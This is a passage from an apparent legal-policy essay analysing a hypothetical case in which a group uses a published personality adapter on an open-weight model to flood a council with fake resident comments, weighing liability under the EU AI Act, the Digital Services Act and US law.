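In the last case, researchers publish a personality adapter. An anonymous group adds it to an open-weight model and generates a thousand comments from invented residents to sway a council's decision.

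The group is clearly the deployer, and because it assembled the system for its own use, it is probably the provider too. It would then be responsible for both marking the text and labelling it. A council decision is a matter of public interest, and nobody has openly taken editorial responsibility for the comments. The group's best defence would be that this was personal activity, but regulators are meant to read that exception narrowly, according to William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*. The law firm also says that a forum that only carries the comments is not a deployer, although the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risk of coordinated manipulation.

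The researchers have a stronger legal position. The AI Act exempts systems and models developed solely for scientific research, and Article 50 applies to complete AI systems, while an adapter is only part of one. Publishing the adapter for anyone to use makes the research exemption less certain. Their liability under Article 5 would depend on whether harmful manipulation was a reasonably likely use and whether they could feasibly have prevented it. A court might treat a general Big Five adapter quite differently from one advertised for finding and pressuring vulnerable people. Account bans and the adapter's licence would do little to stop the group.

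Investigators would have to link the comments to one another and then to the group, perhaps through payments, internet addresses or a member's confession. Even with a confession, they might be unable to show that this adapter produced the text, since a well-written prompt could have given similar results. In the United States, they would also need to identify a law that the group had broken. Lying to a council about who supports a proposal is not wire fraud if the group seeks no money or property, and California's bot law covers votes in elections, not a council's decision on library hours.
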